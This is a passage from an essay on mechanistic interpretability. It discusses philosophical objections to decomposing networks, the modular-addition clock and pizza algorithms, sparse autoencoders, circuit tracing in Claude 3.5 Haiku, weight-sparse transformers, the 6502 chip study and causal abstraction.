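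The meaning of the model's internal states would also remain partly open. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes an internal pattern stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things. If the pattern appears when an experimenter shows the model a cat-shaped cushion, it may stand for cat-shaped things, or it may stand for cats and the model has mistaken the cushion for one. To decide between these readings, we need a theory of what gives a representation its content, as well as a description of what the pattern causes.

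### Are trained networks mechanisms?

Engineers build a network out of units and layers, which suggests that its capacities come from organised causal parts. In an image-recognition network, for example, filters respond to small patterns in the picture, a later step merges the responses of neighbouring units, and the last step gives each category a probability. On a strict view of mechanisms, however, a complete explanation must describe the physical parts at every relevant level. A network is a mathematical description whose units are not usually separate physical objects. An ordinary chip simulates them by multiplying large tables of numbers.

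Rabiza's chapter on explainable AI, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026), offers two replies. One is that an account of a network is a mechanism sketch in Piccinini and Craver's sense, but the missing details rarely matter, because the algorithm limits which hardware can run it and any hardware within those limits will do. Hardware details do matter in some cases, such as running a large language model on a phone.

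Rabiza also compares a network to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a device that moves along a tape divided into squares, reading and writing symbols. We can explain what such a machine computes by describing what the tape and the device do, even if nobody ever builds one. Rabiza argues that a network is likewise a functional mechanism whose purpose is to compute, and that investigators can ask what each component contributes.

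Functional analysis does not need every physical detail, so the point about hardware is enough for it. The comparison with a Turing machine helps less, because whoever defines the machine also states the functions of its tape and device, whereas nobody states the functions of the components that a network learns. This is not a problem on Cummins's definition, which does not require functions to have a designer.

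The harder question is whether the causal parts match the component functions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron helps to represent several unrelated things. Because of this superposition, attempts to localise a concept in one part of a network will typically fail. This is a good objection to searching neuron by neuron, but a weaker one to searching for directions. In Saha and colleagues' networks, directions separated functions that no selection of units could separate. Rabiza accepts that complex networks may still resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others, and that investigators may succeed only with small subsystems.

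### Levels borrowed from designed machines

Chirimuuta questions why anyone expects a complex natural system to have levels that can be studied separately. Marr introduced his three levels with a cash register before he applied them to the brain. Dennett observed that they correspond to the stages of engineering, in which one describes what the device should do, works out how it could do it, and then builds it. A Python programmer can ignore machine code because other engineers have made each Python instruction work reliably. Chirimuuta traces the expectation that nature is similarly organised to Simon's story about watchmakers, which is also about manufacturing.

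Evolution often gives an existing part a second job, which can leave parts influencing one another across levels. The philosopher John Haugeland made a related point using a radio. Its tuner and amplifier each have a narrow, well-defined job, but a random group of connected resistors and transistors from the same radio does not. A group of neurons might also lack such a job.

The same doubt applies to trained networks. Chirimuuta argues that comparing brains to machines was helpful because people understood the machines, and that self-organising networks lack this advantage. In the early days of computing, the mathematician John von Neumann predicted that the builders of automata would one day be as helpless before their creations as people are before complex natural phenomena.

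This argument removes one reason to expect levels in a trained network, but does not show that there are none. Chirimuuta acknowledges that design does not guarantee tidy levels either, since large programs such as Microsoft Word result from years of improvised changes. She accepts that scientists may use levels to simplify a system, as long as they do not assume that the system itself is so simple. Researchers can test such an assumption in a network. If they think a group of units only compares two numbers, they can replace the group with a simple comparison and see whether the network behaves as before.

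### The complexity objection

In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, Schierwagen (2012) goes further than Chirimuuta, arguing that organisms and brains are complex, integrated systems and that such systems are non-decomposable by nature. On this view, better methods would not make brains decomposable, and the same would apply to trained networks if they are integrated in the same way.

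Miłkowski finds the arguments for this conclusion weak. One generalises from a few badly conceived attempts to simulate a cortical column, a small structure in the brain, to the failure of all reverse engineering. Miłkowski says Schierwagen also assumes that the method works only if the parts have the same capacities as the whole and the whole is just their sum. Bechtel and Richardson regard such systems, like a pile of sand whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, as an extreme case. Engineers can completely decompose the binary adder even though it is not just the sum of its parts.

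Miłkowski is right that complexity and organisation do not by themselves make decomposition impossible. But his reply does not rule out that some systems have parts that interact too strongly to separate. Researchers have to examine a particular network to learn whether it is one of these systems.

### Access to the parts

Researchers who study artificial networks have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can read a network's weights and activations exactly. Neuroscientists can usually record only some of the neurons involved, and they never find an animal in exactly the same state twice.

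Good access to a system's parts is not enough to establish what each part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. When researchers briefly silenced one brain region, the birds' singing suffered at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other parts of the circuit, so it exaggerated how much singing depended on the region. In language models, ablating an attention head can instead make the head look less important than it was, because later components may partly compensate for its loss.

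Combining interventions can help reveal when one component compensates for another. In one experiment, mice had to wait before making a movement, and a region on each side of the brain was active while they waited. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its normal activity soon returned, but after they silenced both, normal activity did not return before the wait ended. Together, these results suggest that either side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore the other side's activity. In an artificial neural network, researchers can run thousands of such combinations. Unlike in a finch, they can also hold later components at their original values to prevent them from compensating.

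The premise that investigators can test the parts is more secure for networks than for brains, but investigators can intervene precisely on a network and still be unsure what the results show. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement.

### Porcelain and mainframes

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) object in *Modern Alchemy* to the whole idea of reverse engineering a mind. They argue that "reverse engineering" covers two incompatible activities, which they illustrate with porcelain and computers.

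Europeans tried for centuries to copy Chinese porcelain before the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. A potter can check a copy by comparing properties such as whiteness and translucency with those of the original, and each match is further evidence of success.

A computer can be copied without reproducing its circuits. By 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies were producing their own versions of IBM's System/360. These machines had to run IBM's programs and give the same outputs, but their circuits could be quite different.

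Guest and colleagues accuse cognitive scientists of mixing the method for reverse engineering a computer with the one for a substance such as porcelain. Many say that the mind is a computer, but then defend a neural network as a model of it because the network's activity correlates with brain recordings, which is the kind of check used for porcelain. The historical projects to copy porcelain and computers also relied on inside information, including industrial espionage, whereas the mind has no design plans because nobody engineered it.

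This is a strong criticism of treating correlations as proof that a network works like a brain, but it applies less well to research that tries to explain the network itself. Interpretability researchers can copy the network's file instead of recreating it, and they can intervene on its parts instead of relying on its resemblance to something else. Guest and colleagues also complain that many cognitive scientists claim to be doing functional analysis without providing a functional decomposition, which is a reason to do the analysis properly.

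The point about plans does apply to artificial networks, because a network's architecture does not specify the algorithm it learned. It is as if the Soviet engineers had every circuit diagram but no explanation of the programs.

Comparing outputs will not fill this gap. Guest and colleagues note that no general procedure can determine whether two computers are functionally equivalent. If a language model accepts only texts up to a fixed length, investigators could in principle compare it with a proposed algorithm on every possible text, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens, far too many to test. They therefore also need evidence that the network's parts carry out the algorithm's steps.

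Guest and colleagues also reject the view that people understand a mind only if they can build one. Trained networks show that people can also build a system without understanding it. Miłkowski makes the more modest claim that rebuilding a mechanism is a good way to check whether an explanation of it is complete. Rabiza describes researchers who used their explanation of a trained curve-detecting circuit to set the weights of a new one by hand. The rebuilt detectors closely resembled the trained ones.

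### Four levels for interpreting a network

Vilas and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers can learn from mistakes neuroscientists have made. One mistake is to assume that finding a part that affects a behaviour explains the behaviour. For example, researchers located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but they could not reliably use this finding to choose where to intervene to change a fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers had misdescribed what those layers do because they had not worked out the steps the model takes to produce its answer.

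Their framework adds a level to Marr's three, following a 1976 paper by Marr and Tomaso Poggio. They illustrate it with the recall of facts:

- **Computational level:** given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", the model returns the attribute that completes the fact, Paris.
- **Algorithmic level:** the model raises the scores of words associated with France, with capitals, and with the two together. It combines the scores and chooses the highest.
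- **Primitive operations:** each increase comes from a kind of lookup, in which a "key" detects a pattern in the input and a matching "value" supplies associated information.
- **Implementation:** MLP or attention layers perform the lookups.

In an invented example, "France" might add 3 points each to "Paris" and "euro", while "capital" adds 2 each to "Paris" and "Rome". The two words together add 1 more point to "Paris". The totals are 6 for "Paris", 3 for "euro" and 2 for "Rome", so the model answers "Paris", although either word alone would leave it tied with another answer.

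The levels constrain one another. If no layer could perform the lookups, researchers would have to revise the algorithm they proposed. They can also use a correct algorithm to work out what to look for in the layers. A complete map of the brain's connections was not enough to reveal how it thinks, which disappointed neuroscientists who had hoped it would be, and a complete map of a network has not been enough for interpretability researchers either.

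Vilas and colleagues also recommend severe tests, which a proposed mechanism would probably fail if it were wrong. Researchers can check whether their method rejects false explanations by trying it on a system whose design they already know. They should also compare their predictions with what happens in an untrained network. If the evidence for a lookup is just as good in the untrained network, it is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

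### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

Williams and colleagues, who also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, argue that interpretability researchers often draw a misleading contrast between their work and the study of behaviour. Behavioural experiments help to establish what needs explaining, and they can rule out some mechanisms before anyone looks inside the network. Unusual cases and patterns of error are more useful for this than high scores. An answer of 85 to 36 + 59, for example, suggests that a child forgot to carry.

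The proposed algorithm for recalling facts should leave traces of this kind. If a model that uses it gets the capital of France wrong, it should tend to name another capital or something else associated with France, not an unrelated word. If the errors showed no such pattern, researchers would have reason to doubt that the model uses the algorithm. They could not determine from behaviour alone whether the lookups happen in the MLP or the attention layers, so they would still need to intervene inside the network.

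Vilas and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to state a fact because the fact was missing from its training data, or because the wording of the prompt prevented the model from retrieving it. A good account of the mechanism should distinguish these cases, since rephrasing the question may help only if the model has learned the fact.

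## Trained networks taken apart: from modular addition to language models

Researchers have taken apart at least one trained network almost completely, a small transformer that does modular addition. Modular addition works like counting hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In addition modulo 113, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It had four attention heads, 512 MLP units and about 227,000 weights.

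The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training example right but failed on the others, as if it had memorised a list of answers. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. A memorised list would not contain the answers for unseen pairs, so the network must have learned a general procedure.

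### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. For a given frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The procedure has four steps:

1. Represent *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* by cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. Multiply these values and combine the products, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
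   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. Give every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).
4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks when *c* is the right answer.

For 100 + 50 with *k* = 14, each step of 1 is a turn of about 44.6°. With full turns dropped, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The identities give −0.864 for the cosine of the combined angle and −0.504 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, which is also the angle for 37, so 37 scores 1.

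One frequency alone would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. Eight steps of 44.6° almost complete a turn, so the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer, 37, scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

### Testing the procedure

A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When the researchers replaced the real scores with this sum, the network's error fell, which suggests that most of the remaining 5% was noise.

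The network's individual parts also matched the procedure. For 433 of the 512 MLP units, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the unit's activity. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the error by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. The weights that turn the units' activity into scores relied on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the error, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the roughly 4.73 from random guessing.

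The researchers also removed each frequency from the output in turn. Removing any of the five seriously harmed the network's performance, while removing any of the others did no harm. Few analyses in psychology or neuroscience have this kind of evidence that the operations they propose are both necessary and sufficient.

Once they knew the procedure, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. The network mostly memorised for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it built the five-frequency mechanism, but its accuracy on unseen sums barely changed. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, removed what the network had memorised. Barez and colleagues describe a later account in which grokking is a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one.

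The analysis took a great deal of manual work on a network that does only one task. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

### The clock and the pizza

A network with almost the same design can learn a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. The procedure above, which they call the clock algorithm, multiplies one input by another in its second step, and attention makes this possible. When the researchers fixed attention to weight the inputs equally, the network learned what they call the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle.

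An ordinary clock face shows how averaging can work. The numbers 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 60°. Doubling that gives 120°, the position of 4. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 on a clock. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 240°, and doubling gives 480°, which is 120° after a full turn. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line a midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

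The two algorithms therefore give different scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested for this factor by restricting the fixed-attention network to one frequency at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 33% with one frequency to 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary transformer got every sum right with three frequencies.

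As the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the learned algorithm switched abruptly from one to the other, and some networks learned neither. This is evidence against what Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call the universality hypothesis, that similar circuits recur across models and tasks. If the hypothesis is false, an explanation of one network may be of little use for explaining another.

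McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the two algorithms are versions of one strategy. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the network picks the answer that fits every frequency. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a positive whole number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In the example above, frequency 14 cannot easily separate 37 from 45, but frequency 35 can.

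McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies this strategy needs. For addition modulo 113, their formula shows that six random frequencies are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by 0.6 or more. Doubling the modulus adds less than one to the required number. They found the same slow growth in trained networks.

This unifies the algorithms only at a fairly abstract level, since multiplying and averaging are still different operations. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the operations do not differ in practice. They examined the input to the MLP units in hundreds of trained networks. If attention had already added the angles, as the clock algorithm requires, the points for all pairs of numbers would form a ring. In both kinds of transformer,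 the points instead formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce. They also formed a disc in the trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

The dispute is not quite over. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks trained on addition modulo 31 whose output scores hardly depend on the distance between the inputs. Their values range from 0.976 to 0.990 on the measure that Zhong and colleagues proposed, where anything below 0.6 counts as pizza. But this measure concerns the output scores, and the disc appears at an earlier stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that when networks receive the two numbers side by side, their output scores also depend little on distance, yet they do not use the clock's middle step. A high value on the measure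 is therefore weak evidence for that step.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* also shows that a high explained variance can be misleading. The basic waves of the clock account explain 81% of the variance in artificial data built to follow the pizza algorithm, and the reverse is also true. A researcher who tested only one account could easily mistake 81% for confirmation.

Two other papers from 2026 address why such tidy mechanisms form. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes them to a kind of lottery, in which a neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency, so training on this task does not automatically produce one frequency per neuron.

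### More features than neurons

Most neurons in the modular addition network were good units for decomposition because each worked with one frequency. Neurons in language models are usually poor units, probably because of superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons represents each feature as a direction in activation space instead of using a separate neuron for each.

Three features can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). The readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the first. If the first two are present together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both features read 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. It also makes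 the neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron helps represent all three features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that researchers train to recover such features. It turns a layer's activations *x* into a longer list *f*, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df*

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training sets the tables of weights *E* and *D* and the constants *b* to minimise the difference between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty for active features. In the small example, the three rows of *E* could be the three directions. The activations (1, 0) would then become (1, 0, 0), which identifies the feature that is present.

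A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a layer but not what the network computes from it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input using similar sparse features. In its version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLPs produces a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret than neurons.

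### Tracing a single answer

A replacement model makes mistakes that the original does not. To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction at each layer for whatever the features missed, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are mainly features and corrections and whose connections show how much each node contributes to the next. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions, so researchers can trace the answer back to its sources.

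The graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by changing the same features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate step about the state affects the answer.

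### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. It does not work column by column, as a child would. The graph has two main paths:

- **Size:** features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to one for "about 36 plus about 60", and then to one for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for that pair of endings, and then to one for a sum ending in 5.

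Numbers ending in 5 include 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. The answer is right as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. No step in this account corresponds to carrying a 1.

The intermediate features work like entries in an addition table. The model needs something like them because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so it first has to recognise particular combinations of numbers. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both of the first two, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, which don't equal 5.

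The researchers tested the paths by reversing groups of features, setting them to the negative of their normal values. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, with the final 8 that would be expected if it had added 9 to 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiments support the division into two paths better than they support any exact account of what happens when one is damaged.

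When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That would be a good functional analysis of a child adding on paper, but it is wrong for Haiku, since the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

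The feature for endings in 6 and 9 also has uses outside arithmetic questions. It was active when Haiku had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence about the feature's function than the original sum, because the feature made the same contribution in a task that does not look like addition.

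Ameisen and colleagues link these results to a study of how language models represent numbers, in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found separate components for a number's size and for its value modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models kept most of their ability to add when only these components remained. The last-digit path may therefore be related to the clock algorithm, with a modulus of 10.

### How much tracing explains

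Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The replacement models are imperfect too. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token, and reproduced the MLP outputs with an error of about 22%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded easy ones where the original was very confident. In one representative graph, features accounted for 80% of the important inputs to other nodes, and the unexplained corrections accounted for the rest. On a stricter measure, which gives less credit for partly explained paths, the features' share was 61%.

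The method itself causes some omissions. Because the researchers fix the attention patterns, they cannot explain why the model attends to one place rather than another. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B but not to the process that identified 1945 as correct. The graphs also normally omit inactive features, although an answer can depend on one feature suppressing another.

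Features can be narrower than the functions researchers are looking for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. They often group similar features by hand, so some of the simplicity of the published diagrams comes from this grouping. Features can also be mislabelled. The researchers first thought the feature for endings in 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5, and found the mistake by checking all 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. They have no such exhaustive check for a feature that seems to represent a harmful request.

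Replacement models also become less reliable over many layers. When the researchers made the same change in both the original model and its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each layer after that.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a useful independent check because it examines a behaviour that other researchers had already analysed. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the small language model GPT-2 has to complete the second year with a later one. The earlier analysis had found neurons that favour years after the starting year. Goodfire found features that were active before larger numbers, as expected, but some favoured large numbers whatever the starting year, so one could favour 62 even after 90. Goodfire could not fully explain the difference. One possibility is that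 the transcoder divides the computation differently from the model's own neurons.

### Taking the weights apart

A transcoder replaces part of the network, so it doesn't directly show which of the original weights do what. Parameter decomposition instead splits each table of original weights into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output.

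Suppose one piece reads along (0.6, 0.8) and sends the result to the first output, while another reads along (0.8, −0.6) and sends its result to the second. Together they make this table:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Output 1** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Output 2** | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Every number in the table affects the output for some input, but the table does only two jobs. For the input (3, 4), the first piece gives 5 and the second gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so a researcher could remove the second piece without changing the output for that input.

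*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define a good decomposition. The pieces must be simple and add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Removing the pieces it does not need for that input, fully or partly and in any combination, must leave the output almost unchanged.

The last condition is demanding because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result. If a test always removed them together, both would wrongly appear to do nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train the decomposition against the most damaging removals their program can find.

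Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It balanced using few pieces against reproducing the model's output better than transcoders did, and its pieces were about as easy to interpret. The method also handles attention layers, which cross-layer transcoders do not decompose. Pieces in those layers typically spanned several attention heads, and one pair detected "it" together with a verb such as "is". A researcher who ablated one head at a time could easily miss such a function. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their analysis to hand-edit the weights the model uses to predict emotions, and the behaviour changed as they intended. They add that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that a realistic network has such mechanisms.

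There are many ways to split the same weights into pieces. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the options by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. They applied their method to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues studied. They recovered mechanisms behind a well-known circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence, such as Mary in "John gave a drink to Mary".

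### Networks trained with few connections

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to take apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread a concept over many units.

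The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that were equally good at predicting code. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 nodes (units or other single channels) and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

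Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by ablation. Holding everything outside a circuit at its average value preserved performance on the task, while ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but closing quotations uses only 9 of them, so explaining how the network does this task leaves the other 32 unexplained.

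Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, but the same 2 brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, which may be too low to count as nested. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make errors on long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same errors. Correctly predicting a new kind of error supports the proposed mechanism better than fitting examples the model already handled.

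*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights. It reports that researchers can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, far more than in ordinary networks. A weight may still contribute differently to different circuits, so one label may not describe everything it does.

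For a network of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits clearer but reduces the network's ability. Sparse networks are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Larger networks improve the trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two at every layer. The first results are promising, but the sparse network is a substitute for the original, so researchers have to check its mechanisms against the original's, as they do with a transcoder.

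## How to tell a true decomposition from a false one

A good way to test a decomposition method is to try it on a system people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate them all. They treated the chip as a brain, treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours, and analysed it with standard neuroscience methods.

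Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers and storing the result. Its adder is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A method that works should lead an investigator towards this description.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. In some cases only one game stopped, so a neuroscientist could have found a double dissociation and wrongly concluded that one transistor was specialized for Donkey Kong and another for Space Invaders.

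That conclusion would be wrong, because the transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and none of them is specialised for a game. A transistor can be necessary for Donkey Kong but not for Pitfall because the two programs use the chip differently, and a fourth game would probably give a different pattern. The experiment correctly showed which games need which transistors, but it didn't show what each transistor does.

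Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical summary of all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the chip's operation, but identifying them does not explain how it processes information.

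Critics doubted that a chip is a fair stand-in for a brain. A reader's comment on Slashdot quotes Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist, calling the 6502 "about as different from a brain as it could be". Jonas and Kording agree that the differences are large and warn against generalising from chips to brains. But they say many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, has only one kind of transistor and does exactly the same thing every time. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

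A fairer complaint is that the behaviour studied, starting a video game, uses many functions at once, and the simulator was too slow to play the games for long. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum. The study therefore does not show that removing parts is useless, only that an investigator with perfect access to every part of a system with a clear decomposition can still identify the wrong functions.

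### Swapping values

Researchers who study neural networks have a more demanding test than removal. They write down a simple algorithm, match each of its intermediate results to some part of the network, and check that changing those results affects the network and the algorithm in the same way. If it does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it first adds *a* and *b* to get a subtotal *s*, and then adds *c*. The researcher believes that a certain group of units holds *s*. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, and it answers 6. Then she runs it on 4, 5 and 7, records the activations of the group, and copies them into the first run. If the group holds *s*, the first run now has a subtotal of 9 instead of 3, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Other ideas about the group lead to other predictions:

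| What the group holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| The final total | 16 |

Ablating the group would show only that the answer depends on it. The swap also tests what the group contributes, and it uses activations that the network actually produces. One correct prediction could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the percentage of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's, which they call the interchange intervention accuracy.

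Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. Then for every permitted change *i*,

τ(result of running the network after *i*) = result of running the algorithm after ω(*i*)

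In the example, τ reads the subtotal off the group of units, and ω turns "copy in these activations" into "set *s* to 9".

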